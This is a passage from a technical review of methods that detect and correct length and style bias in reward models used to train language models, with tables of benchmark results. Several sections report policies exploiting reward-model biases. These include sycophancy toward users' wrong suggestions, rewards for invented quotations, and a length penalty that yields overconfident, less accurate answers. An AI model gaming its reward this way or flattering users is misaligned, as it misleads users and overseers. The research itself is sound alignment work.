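Suppose a short answer has a quality score of 2 and a length score of 0, and a longer one has scores of 1.7 and 1. If the total is the quality score plus $g$ times the length score, the short answer has the higher total when $g = 0.1$ (2 to 1.8), but the longer one does when $g = 0.8$ (2.5 to 2). Training combines the Bradley-Terry loss on this total with a separate Bradley-Terry loss for each head and constraints like ODIN's.

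The team compared four reward models on WebGPT, one of them trained on length-balanced pairs. The last two columns show how often each model picked the wrong answer.

| Training | Accuracy | Correlation of length and reward | Failures, longer answer chosen | Failures, shorter answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2 | 0.51 | 19.5 | 64.2 |
| Length balancing | 59.1 | −0.11 | 44.3 | 37.2 |
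| ODIN | 57.9 | −0.07 | 45.1 | 39.1 |
| ALBM | 63.2 | −0.02 | 30.5 | 46.6 |

Length balancing and ODIN both lowered accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts that Bu and colleagues call length-sensitive. They conclude that these methods suppress length where users value it. But they classed a prompt as length-sensitive because annotators had chosen the longer answer. A model that always prefers the longer answer will rarely fail on such prompts, so removing that preference raises the failure rate even if no user cared about length. The test labels may also contain the annotators' own length bias, in which case correcting the reward model's bias would lower its measured accuracy.

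Favouring length again doesn't fully explain ALBM's advantage, though. The bell-curve estimate puts the effect of content on its margin at 0.30 standard deviations, against 0.25 for the ordinary model and 0.20 for ODIN. The effect of length is 0.21, about a third of the ordinary model's 0.61. The near-zero correlation doesn't reflect this remaining preference for length, probably because it pools answers to different prompts.

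In all four further comparisons, ALBM was more accurate than length balancing and ODIN, but it was less accurate than the ordinary model on Stack Exchange data and with two other base models. ODIN does not always reduce accuracy. Zhao and colleagues found no loss with Qwen and a small gain with Gemma.

It is unclear how much the prompt-dependent weight contributes, because Bu and colleagues didn't test ALBM with the same weight for every prompt. They examined four forum topics, including baking and legal advice, by lengthening one answer and shortening the other. ALBM's reliance on length followed the variation in human ratings across topics more closely than ODIN's did. But the weight is learned from the same preference labels as the rest of the model, so if annotators favour needlessly long legal advice, ALBM will learn to give it higher scores.

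### Teaching length as an instruction

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, found that ordinary reward models can't use length requirements stated in the prompt. Given two suitable answers, the models did about as well as chance at picking the one that met a stated word limit.

Prompts in general had little effect on the same models' choices. When the team replaced each prompt with the words "empty prompt", the models picked the same answer as before in roughly nine cases out of ten. Their accuracy stayed at about 60 per cent, close to the 59.8 per cent that always choosing the longer answer would achieve on this test set.

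Simply adding word limits to the prompts in ordinary pairs taught the models to check length but made them worse at judging quality. Cai and colleagues therefore keep the answer fixed and compare two prompts. They pair the chosen answer $y_c$ with the original prompt $x$ and with a version $x^1$ whose word limit it breaks. They pair the rejected answer $y_r$ with $x$ and with a version $x^2$ whose limit it meets. The loss is

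$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x^1,y_c)\big) \;-\; \lambda \log\sigma\big(r(x^2,y_r) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

For example, a chosen answer of 200 words should score higher for the original question than for the same question with a 100-word limit. Both sides of the comparison contain the same answer, so the reward model can't predict the label from length alone and has to relate the length to the instruction.

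The method assumes that a model which learns to treat length as an instruction to follow will stop rewarding it when there is no such instruction. The loss doesn't enforce this, because a bonus added to every long answer appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. Any reduction in length bias must therefore come from how the network generalises. Cai and colleagues report that, across several base models, length bias fell and the models followed length instructions better.

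### Judging by relevant differences

RightDiff (Chen et al., 2026) is a generative reward model, which writes out a comparison of two answers and then names the better one. To separate style from content, it first lists the differences between the answers and marks each as material or immaterial. Length and decorative formatting count as immaterial unless the prompt asks for them. The model then turns the material differences into criteria, judges both answers on each criterion and picks a winner.

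A much larger language model created the training examples by carrying out these steps one at a time. It wrote the criteria from the list of differences without seeing the full answers, which made it harder to invent criteria to justify a first impression. Chen and colleagues kept only the examples whose verdict matched the human label, and used 50,000 of them to teach RightDiff the format.

Reinforcement learning on 5,000 harder pairs followed, with the reward

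$$R = R_{\text{correct}} \times \frac1K \sum_{(i,j)} s_{ij}.$$

$R_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. $K$ is the number of points in the reference list, and $s_{ij}$ measures how well one of RightDiff's points matches one of the reference points. If the reference list has four points and RightDiff's matches score 1, 0.8 and 0.6, a correct verdict gets a reward of 0.6 and a wrong one gets 0. Each point can match only one other, and points beyond the length of the reference list don't count, so vague statements and long lists don't increase the reward.

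The ablation shows why the second factor matters. In the table, a correct verdict is poorly supported if its reasons don't match the reference list.

| Training of the 8-billion-parameter model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Poorly supported verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5% |
| Then reward for correct verdicts | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6% |
| Then full RightDiff reward | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1% |

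Rewarding only correct verdicts raised the RewardBench score but lowered the RM-Bench score, as expected if the model had learned to rely on style. The full reward raised both scores. The last column is weaker evidence because RightDiff was trained to match reference lists of the same kind. A language model also wrote those lists, so RightDiff could learn that model's mistakes about which differences matter.

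Like ALBM, RightDiff can treat length differently for each prompt, but its output includes reasons that a developer can check. It also takes more compute to run, since it may generate thousands of tokens where an ordinary reward model returns one number. Because it compares two answers instead of scoring each one, a developer would have to convert its comparisons into scores before using it with PPO.

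## Correcting a reward model after it has been trained

Many developers use a reward model that someone else trained and published, often without access to its training data. Even those who trained their own may discover a new bias long after training. Correcting the finished model takes less time and computing power than retraining it, and developers can adjust or remove the correction.

How a developer can correct a trained reward model depends on which parts of it they can access. A developer who sees only the scores can subtract an estimate of how much length adds to them. One who can also change the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, can remove the part that represents length before the model computes a score. A developer who can change the weights can edit the preference head. Commercial interfaces usually provide only the scores.

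### Subtracting the expected reward for each length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, need only a set of answers and their scores. They assume that the reward is the sum of a true reward and a bonus $b$ that depends only on the answer's length $\ell$:

$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(\ell).$$

The method estimates the length bonus by local regression. For each length, it takes the answers closest in length (a third of the dataset in the larger experiments) and fits a straight line to their rewards, giving the closest answers the most weight. The line's value at that length is the expected reward. The method then repeats the fit with less weight on answers far from the line, so that a few odd scores don't distort the result. Subtracting the expected reward from the actual one gives the calibrated reward.

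Suppose answer A has 1,800 characters and a reward of 2.6, while answer B has 600 characters and a reward of 2.1, so A wins by 0.5. In the scored dataset, answers of about 1,800 characters average 2.4 and answers of about 600 average 1.5. Subtracting these averages gives calibrated rewards of 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B, so B now wins by 0.4.

Subtracting the full 0.9 difference that the regression predicts from length is right only if long answers are no better than short ones on average, which Huang and colleagues assume. If answers of A's length really were better by 0.5 on average, only 0.4 of that difference would be bias, and A should still win by 0.1. Like ODIN's penalty, the regression also pools answers to all prompts. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail for some kinds of request, and they let the developer multiply the correction by a constant. A constant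 of 0.5 would reduce the correction to 0.45 and leave A ahead by 0.05.

In the original tests, from September 2024, calibration raised the RewardBench scores of 33 reward models by an average of 2.93 points. Five models got worse, by about one point at most. Applying a fixed penalty per character before calibrating increased the average gain to 3.11 points. The average absolute correlation between length and reward fell from 0.29 to 0.02, but this was almost guaranteed because Huang and colleagues measured the correlation on the same answers they used to fit the regression.

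This kind of correction also has an advantage on RewardBench, where always picking the shorter answer scores 60 per cent overall and about 90 per cent on the Chat-Hard subset. The best average result came from multiplying the correction by 1.4, which is an overcorrection under the method's own assumption. Part of the gain may therefore come from a new preference for short answers.

Huang and colleagues also used calibrated rewards to label pairs for DPO. In four combinations of policy and reward model, the policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 7 to 10 points compared with the original rewards, and its answers became 15 to 24 per cent shorter. The method takes 30 seconds on one processor for 300,000 answers. It can also correct for Markdown, and doing so raised the RewardBench score by 1.86 points. Correcting for length and Markdown together raised the score by 2.58 points,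 less than correcting for length alone.

### Removing a direction from the activations

Calibration leaves the reward model's internal workings alone. In March 2026, Fein and colleagues published a method that changes what reaches the preference head. They used their grade-school mathematics problems, each with a concise and a padded correct solution, and recorded the final-layer activations $h$ at the last token of each solution. Subtracting the average for the concise solutions from the average for the padded ones gives a direction for verbosity. Scaled to length one, this direction is $p$, and the correction is

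$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p .$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the corrected activations have no component along $p$. The preference head then scores $h'$ as usual. If that head is a single linear layer with weights $w$, replacing $w$ with $w - \alpha (w^\top p)\,p$ has the same effect, so a developer could change the weights once instead of correcting the activations.

The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above an incorrect one, before and after the correction. The incorrect solutions were about as long as the concise correct ones.

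| Reward model | Correct solution concise | Correct solution verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

The scores in the verbose column move in opposite directions because the models were originally biased in opposite directions. Suppose a concise solution has a component of 1 along $p$ and a verbose one has a component of 3. If the preference head subtracts 0.4 points per unit, as a model biased against padding might, the verbose solution loses 0.8 points relative to the concise one, and removing $p$ restores them. If the head adds 0.4 points per unit, the verbose solution gains 0.8 points relative to the concise one, and removing $p$ takes them away. The developer doesn't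 need to know in advance which way the model is biased.

DeBERTa's 83.7 per cent came from its preference for long answers. The correction almost closed the gap between its two columns, as intended, but left both figures slightly below chance because removing the bias did not teach the model to recognise correct solutions. AllenAI-Llama-8B could already recognise correct solutions, so the correction let it recognise long ones too, although a gap of 6.4 points remained. The gain for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant.

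Outside mathematics, the effect was less clear. On RewardBench 2, a newer and more varied test, average accuracy across the five models fell from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. The correlation between length and reward fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for DeBERTa but rose from 0.37 to 0.44 for AllenAI-Llama-8B. Fein and colleagues interpret this rise as the removal of a bias against long answers. But the model already tended to score longer answers higher on this benchmark, so the rise may not be an improvement. A direction learned from padded mathematics solutions may not work for every other kind of answer.

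The method worked well for expressions of doubt. Before the correction, adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average. Removing a direction for hedging left almost no penalty in any of the models. The method reduced but did not eliminate position bias, a preference for answer options that come first or last in a list.

Sycophancy persisted, with the reward models preferring a user's wrong suggestion 24 to 63 per cent of the time even on questions they could answer correctly. Removing a direction for agreement often made them reject correct suggestions too. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B on one set of questions, it reduced preference for wrong suggestions from 54.5 to 30.2 per cent, but it also reduced preference for correct suggestions from 65.9 to 26.2 per cent on questions the model otherwise got wrong. The reward models also remained sensitive to the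 writing styles of particular language models.

Fein and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models represent each bias. In AllenAI-Llama-8B, a simple classifier could tell verbose from concise solutions almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance after they removed one direction. In Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the classifier still did well above chance after the removal, which suggests that the smaller model represents length along several directions. Classifiers had much more trouble telling agreement with a correct user from agreement with a mistaken one, so there was no clean direction to remove.

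### Holding selected neurons at their median

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (April 2026) presents CIRM, a method that intervenes on individual neurons throughout the model. It targets five style features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and the share of an answer's words that also appear in the prompt.

To apply CIRM, the researchers ran 500 RewardBench examples through a reward model and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token. For each feature, such as length, they ranked the neurons by how strongly their activations correlated with it and selected those with the most positive and most negative correlations. When the model scores a new answer, CIRM replaces each selected neuron's activation with its median over the 500 examples. These neurons then have the same values for both answers in a pair, so they can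 no longer make one score higher than the other. Style can still affect the scores if the rest of the network also carries information about it. A neuron that correlates with length may also carry useful information, which the replacement discards.

The researchers chose the number of neurons separately for each feature, using the same 500 examples. They selected 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GRM, a 2-billion-parameter model, and under 0.1 per cent in FsfairX, a larger one. Most of the neurons with the strongest correlations were in the early layers.

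CIRM caused almost no loss of accuracy. RewardBench scores rose by less than 0.2 points for both models. The overall RM-Bench score rose by 0.6 points for GRM and fell by 0.1 for FsfairX. The researchers also tested length calibration on the same models.

| Reward model | RM-Bench Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, original | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 |
| GRM, length calibration | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 |
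| GRM, CIRM | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 |
| FsfairX, original | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 |
| FsfairX, length calibration | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 |
| FsfairX, CIRM | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 |

A reward model that favours elaborate answers gets part of its Easy score from that bias, so a successful correction should usually lower the score. CIRM's Easy scores were stable mainly because it corrected so little, though the paper presents this stability as an advantage over calibration, which lowers Easy accuracy to raise Hard accuracy. By the bell-curve estimate applied earlier to RM-Bench, a richer style shifts GRM's reward margin by 0.61 standard deviations before CIRM and 0.57 after it. For FsfairX, the effect of style did not fall.

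Calibration almost removed GRM's preference for elaborate answers, leaving a shift of 0.04. In FsfairX, it turned a shift of 0.60 towards elaborate answers into one of 0.30 towards plain ones. The overall RM-Bench score was 71.3 per cent both before and after calibration, so it does not reflect this reversal.

Using CIRM to label training pairs seemed to help. A Llama 3 policy trained on FsfairX's labels had a length-controlled win rate of 39.5 per cent with CIRM and 37.8 per cent without it. But FsfairX chose the longer answer in 63 per cent of the pairs either way, so a weaker preference for length probably doesn't explain the improvement.

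### BiasReducer: choosing which biases to edit

In both of these internal methods, the developer decides which biases to correct, and the correction is the same for every dataset. BiasReducer, which Liu and colleagues released in September 2026, prepares edits for seven features: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. It then chooses which edits to use for each new set of answers.

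To isolate style features such as length, researchers trained a small network on the differences between a reward model's activations for chosen and rejected answers. The network compresses each difference into a list of numbers, with one reserved for each style feature, and reconstructs the difference from that list. Training pushes the number for length, for example, to track the difference in word count, and to rise or fall when a rewrite makes an answer longer or shorter. Another number captures side effects that all rewrites share, so that they aren't mistaken for a style feature.

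The edit itself changes only the weights $w$ of the preference head. Let $C$ be the covariance between the activations and the number for one feature, measured over the training answers. The new weights are

$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^\top C}{C^\top C}\,C .$$

This has the same form as Fein and colleagues' correction, with $C$ in place of $p$. It multiplies the covariance between the reward and the feature by $1-\lambda$, so $\lambda = 1$ reduces the covariance to zero and $\lambda = 1.5$ reverses its sign and halves its size. BiasReducer tries values of $\lambda$ up to 2 and keeps the one that changes the rewards most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than two percentage points. This rule can favour overcorrection, and for one reward model it set $\lambda$ to 1.5 for length.

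For a new dataset, BiasReducer ranks the features in two ways, by how strongly the reward varies with each one and by how much the corresponding edit would change the rewards. It adds the two ranks and applies the edit with the best total. A second version combines up to four edits. Neither version requires human preference labels.

Liu and colleagues tested five reward models on RM-Bench's Hard pairs, on JudgeBiasBench, and on Arena-StyleConflict, which they built from real Chatbot Arena votes without rewriting any answers. In each of Arena-StyleConflict's 1,000 pairs, the voter preferred the shorter answer, and the other answer is at least 1.3 times as long and has at least as much Markdown. The table gives average accuracy, and its last row shows the same models after extra training with RRM's borrowed answers.

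| | RM-Bench Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.5 | 32.8 | 67.0 |
| BiasReducer, one edit | 58.7 (+6.2) | 48.5 (+15.7) | 73.0 (+6.0) |
| BiasReducer, combined edits | 60.8 (+8.3) | 50.8 (+18.0) | 73.9 (+6.9) |
| Extra training with RRM | 56.7 (+4.2) | 37.6 (+4.8) | 71.6 (+4.6) |

The original accuracy of 32.8 per cent is good evidence of a problem, because the answers are ordinary and the votes are real. The improvement is harder to interpret, because a model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100 per cent on Arena-StyleConflict, and a bias against elaborate answers also raises accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard pairs. Liu and colleagues don't report Easy accuracy, which would show whether the edits went too far. A matching set of votes in which people preferred the longer answer would be equally useful.

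An edit's name may not fully describe what it changes. For one reward model, BiasReducer ranked sycophancy as the most important feature on RM-Bench, even though that benchmark varies only length and formatting. Editing sycophancy raised Hard accuracy by 4.4 points. The direction labelled sycophancy probably captures other aspects of style too.

The downstream tests are better evidence, because they measure quality as well as style. Liu and colleagues edited a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model and used Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, instructed not to reward length or formatting. In best-of-256 sampling with combined edits, the share of needlessly verbose answers fell from 65 to 59 per cent for a Qwen policy and from 74 to 62 per cent for a Llama policy. Quality stayed about the same, at 4.97 against 4.96 for Qwen and 4.49 against 4.43 for Llama on a ten-point scale.

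The team then trained both policies by reinforcement learning with GRPO and tested them on 100 new prompts.

| Policy and reward | Quality (1–10) | Needlessly verbose | Sycophantic | Mean words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| Original reward | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| Edited reward | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B before training | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
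| Original reward | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| Edited reward | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

With the edited reward, both policies wrote shorter answers than with the original reward, and the judge found no loss of quality. The answers did not become much shorter than before training, as they probably would have if the edits had created a strong bias against long answers. The sycophancy results are less certain, since a fall from 8 to 4 per cent is a difference of only four answers.

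### Access, coverage and overcorrection

| Method | What the developer needs | Features corrected at once | Evidence on overcorrection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length calibration | Scores for a few hundred answers or more | One or two | Reversed FsfairX's style bias on RM-Bench |
| Direction removal | Final-layer activations | Four in the largest test | Full removal sometimes discarded useful information |
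| CIRM | Activations in every layer | Five | None on RM-Bench, but little correction either |
| BiasReducer | Final-layer activations and head weights | Up to four of seven | Strengths above 1 reverse a bias, and the main tests can't detect this |

Fein and colleagues tested direction removal by adding a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer. A good reward model should prefer high confidence when the answer is right and low confidence when it is wrong. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness rose from 0.27 to 0.33 when they removed half the component, but fell to 0.10 when they removed all of it. The right strength of removal differed between models, so a developer has to test several strengths.

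Calibration is the only choice for a model that returns only scores. With more access, direction removal is the simplest method to try first for length bias, and BiasReducer is more useful when nobody knows which style feature matters most. Fein and colleagues found that direction removal did better overall than calibration in best-of-n sampling.

None of these studies reports a test on separate attribute heads. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* used models that return a single score, as did the work of Fein and of Liu and colleagues. Huang and colleagues describe their 33 models as trained with the Bradley-Terry loss.

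These methods should, in principle, be straightforward to apply to a model like SMORM. Calibration can use the final combined score. However, removing a direction from the shared activations would change every head, including the verbosity head, which might then no longer detect wordy answers. A developer could avoid this by editing each head's weights separately, removing the length direction from the preference and helpfulness heads but not from the verbosity head.

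## What happens when a policy is trained on the corrected reward

Developers usually test a correction on audit data, a fixed set of answers that they score before and after applying it. A policy trained with the corrected reward writes different answers, and the correction may not work on those. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (May 2026), Lamparth and colleagues report an experiment in which a length penalty made a policy's answers shorter, but also more confident and less accurate. They call this bias substitution because the policy stops exploiting one bias in the reward model and starts exploiting another.

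### How removing one bias can strengthen another

The paper treats a correction as a subtraction. A linear regression on the audit data estimates how much the reward changes with length and with each of the other features on a list. The developer then subtracts the length part:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g_\ell\,\ell(x,y),$$

where $\ell$ is the answer's length and $g_\ell$ its coefficient. Repeating the regression on the same audit data then gives a length coefficient of exactly zero and leaves the other coefficients unchanged. The arithmetic guarantees this, so it is no evidence that the correction will work on other answers.

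The effect of training also depends on which features go together in the starting model's answers. Suppose a reward is the sum of length, confidence and quality, each measured in standard deviations. The starting model's longer answers are less confident (a correlation of −0.5), because hedging takes up words, and slightly better (0.3). Confidence and quality are uncorrelated. If the features follow bell curves and $\beta = 1$, the paper's formula gives these averages for the trained policy, relative to the starting model:

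| Reward used in training | Length | Confidence | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Length removed | −0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The corrected reward gives confidence the same weight as before, but the policy's answers become more confident because the reward for length had been suppressing confidence. Their quality falls because the longer answers were slightly better. If length, confidence and quality are uncorrelated in the audit data, there would be no sign of either change in that data.

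Length and hedging do go together in practice. Lamparth and colleagues cite earlier findings that models hedge and elaborate more when they are unsure, and that reward models score the same answer higher when it comes with a higher stated confidence. A length penalty therefore further discourages hedging, which the reward model already scores lower.

Sycophancy may also be linked to length. The team analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to people who described a personal conflict and whom Reddit users judged to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were 125 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A language model decided which answers counted as endorsements. When the team instead used a yes-or-no verdict that each model gave separately, they found no reliable link with length.

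### Six possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy trained on the corrected reward with one trained on the original. They check whether true quality changes and whether the average of any other spurious feature changes.

| True quality | Other spurious features stay the same | At least one changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
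| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Overcorrection happens either because the penalty is too strong or because the correction removes useful information that the feature carries. A developer can find out which by trying weaker corrections. If any of them gives better answers than no correction, the penalty was too strong. Otherwise, the correction probably removed useful information.

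The same method can also succeed or fail depending on the audit data a developer fits it to. In one of the paper's worked examples, the reward is a curved function of length, so its estimated slope, which is used as the length weight, varies with the lengths of the audit answers. When the audit answers are of average length, the estimated weight is 1.0, and subtracting the length term from the reward lowers true quality by 0.10. When they are 1.5 standard deviations shorter, the estimated weight is −1.4, and subtracting the term raises true quality by 0.14.

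Some of these labels are too harsh. A length correction that shortens answers without changing their quality counts as having no effect, though many developers would be pleased with it. A change in another feature counts as substitution in either direction, so shorter answers of equal quality that also contain less flattery would be "neutral substitution". Reporting the direction and size of each change is therefore more useful than reporting the label alone.

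The scheme can also miss real problems. It tracks only features classed as spurious, so it misses a shift towards a feature that carries some information about quality, such as extra detail. It also compares only averages, which might not change if half the answers became more confident and half became less so.

### A length penalty that made a policy less accurate

In the main experiment, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, which compares several answers to each prompt. The reward was the score from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model minus a fixed penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They ran each penalty setting with four random seeds, for a total of 12 runs of 600 steps each. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, and answers during training were limited to 256 tokens.

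They then tested the policies on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answer and an estimate of how likely that answer is to be right. The table gives averages over the four seeds.

| | Starting model | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
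| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Confidence separates right from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Right answers abandoned when challenged | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The fifth row is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. With the strongest penalty, stated confidence rose and became less informative. The last row measures sycophancy, which did not change significantly.

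Training without a penalty did not change accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused the damage. The usual checks would not have revealed this damage, because answers became shorter as intended and MMLU accuracy held steady. Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful substitution, with confidence as the feature that replaced length.

The loss of accuracy is better established than this explanation. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.24 without the penalty and by 0.43 with the strongest penalty. Lower accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that 0.19 increase, and higher stated confidence for only 0.04. The team did not test whether the reward model favoured stated confidence in the trained policy's answers. They also did not count refusals, which would lower accuracy too, though they think more refusals are unlikely. The penalty may have damaged the policy's recall of facts for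 reasons largely unrelated to sounding confident.

The strongest penalty, 8 points, also overcorrected for length, making answers 11 per cent shorter than the starting model's. Without any penalty, training lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, so there was little length bias to remove, and a 4-point penalty brought the length back to about where it had started. With the 4-point penalty, TriviaQA accuracy fell by 4 percentage points, which is within the range of chance for four seeds. The damage was clear only with the 8-point penalty, and even then the seeds varied so much that the 95 per cent interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

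Other evidence suggests that features besides confidence could replace length. Lamparth and colleagues describe an audit of the same Skywork model by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, using rewrites that kept each answer's length fixed. The reward model favoured 10 of the 17 features tested even though a stronger language model disfavoured them. These 10 included triple spaces between words, made-up supporting details and an invented quotation from a named official.

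### Two published corrections under best-of-n

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published methods, Huang and colleagues' length calibration and Fein and colleagues' direction removal. Fein, Lamparth and Mykel Kochenderfer worked on both direction removal and the re-test, so they were comparing their own method with a competing one.

A 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each of five reward models picked the answer it scored highest, with and without a correction. The team fitted the corrections on one set of prompts and tested them on others.

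Calibration worked by the usual measure, the correlation between length and reward across all answers. On AlpacaEval prompts, the absolute value of this correlation, averaged over the five models, fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n sampling only compares answers to the same prompt, so the table shows the average correlation within prompts. It also shows the length-controlled win rate of the corrected model's choices against the original model's.

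| Reward model | Correlation, original | Calibration | Direction removal | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, direction removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4 | 54.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7 | 46.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1 | 51.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2 | 51.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2 | 51.8 |

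After calibration, the within-prompt correlation was negative for four of the five models, three of which had previously favoured longer answers. The average absolute correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. On grade-school mathematics problems, calibration had the opposite effect and left all five models favouring longer answers.

Because calibration pools answers to all prompts, it also removes differences between prompts. If some prompts get both longer answers and higher rewards, the curve is too steep for comparing answers to the same prompt, and the correction penalizes length too much. In mathematics, harder problems probably get longer solutions and lower rewards, so the correction would add points for length.

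Calibration, left at its default strength for every model, had little effect on quality. It changed the AlpacaEval win rate by less than two points either way, and average accuracy in mathematics fell from 62.1 to 61.2 per cent. Most of that fall came from AllenAI-Llama-8B, which lost 3.6 points.

A better statistic on ordinary audit data would have revealed this failure without policy-induced data, because the within-prompt correlations come from the starting model's answers before any selection.

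AllenAI-Llama-8B is stronger evidence that audit statistics can mislead. Direction removal brought its within-prompt correlation almost to zero, yet its choices then won only 46.2 per cent of comparisons, the worst result in the table. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B improved slightly despite having the largest correlation after calibration, at −0.228, so even within-prompt correlation, the right kind to measure, did not predict which corrections would help.

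### What audit data cannot settle

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no statistic computed only from audit data can always distinguish between success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection. The proof keeps the audit data, the reward, the correction and the true quality of every answer the same, and changes only the starting model.

The reward is again the sum of length, confidence and quality, as in the example above. The three features are unrelated in the audit data, but length may correlate with confidence or quality in the starting models. With $\beta = 1$, removing length from the reward changes the policy's average confidence by minus the correlation between length and confidence, and its average quality by minus the correlation between length and quality.

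| Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

(The published proof uses a length–confidence correlation of +0.5 in the middle two cases, so confidence falls there. Reversing the sign gives the more worrying case and doesn't affect the argument.)

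The audit data are identical in all four rows, so any number calculated from them, including accuracy on RewardBench or RM-Bench, must be identical too. This would be true even if the developer knew the true quality of every audit answer.

The variance of style differences is one of these numbers. For random pairs of audit answers in this example, length contributes a variance of 2 to the reward margin before the correction and 0 afterwards. Length and confidence together contribute 4 before and 2 afterwards. These drops are the same in all four outcomes. So even if SMORM's smaller variances did show that style affected its scores less on RM-Bench, they wouldn't show that a policy trained with it would write better answers. The theorem covers corrections to an existing reward, while SMORM is a newly trained model, but the reasoning still applies because the same two reward models can produce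 different results with different starting models.

The theorem proves that audit tests can be uninformative, using starting models chosen for the purpose. It doesn't estimate how often this happens, so it doesn't show that audit tests are uninformative in general. The paper's earlier abstract said that the different outcomes produce identical observations, while the current one says that they *can*.

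Audit scores predict policy performance to some extent. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise. The correlation between RewardBench accuracy and the quality of the resulting policies was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. However, these models differed in label noise, and accuracy may be a poorer guide when reward models differ mainly in their biases.

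The proof also requires audit answers that differ from the starting model's. If the audit data are the starting model's answers, a developer can estimate the trained policy's averages by weighting each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, with the weights scaled to sum to one for each prompt. This works best when training changes the policy only a little. With $\beta = 1$, an answer scoring 2 points higher than another counts 7.4 times as much. With $\beta = 0.1$, it counts about 485 million times as much, so a single answer determines the estimate for each prompt.

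A companion theorem states that a developer can always identify the outcome if they also have answers from the policies trained with the original and corrected rewards, and know the true quality and every listed spurious feature of those answers. This nearly restates the definitions, since the outcomes are defined by changes in true quality and those features. Developers can use the theorem to decide what to measure, but nobody observes true quality directly, and the guarantee covers only the listed features.

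### What 30 published studies measured

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 studies of ways to reduce bias in reward models or in direct preference training. None had measured enough to establish a clean success.

| Evidence about trained or selected policies | Studies |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality rose, but too few other features were tracked | 12 |
| The method's effect on quality was not measured or not isolated | 13 |

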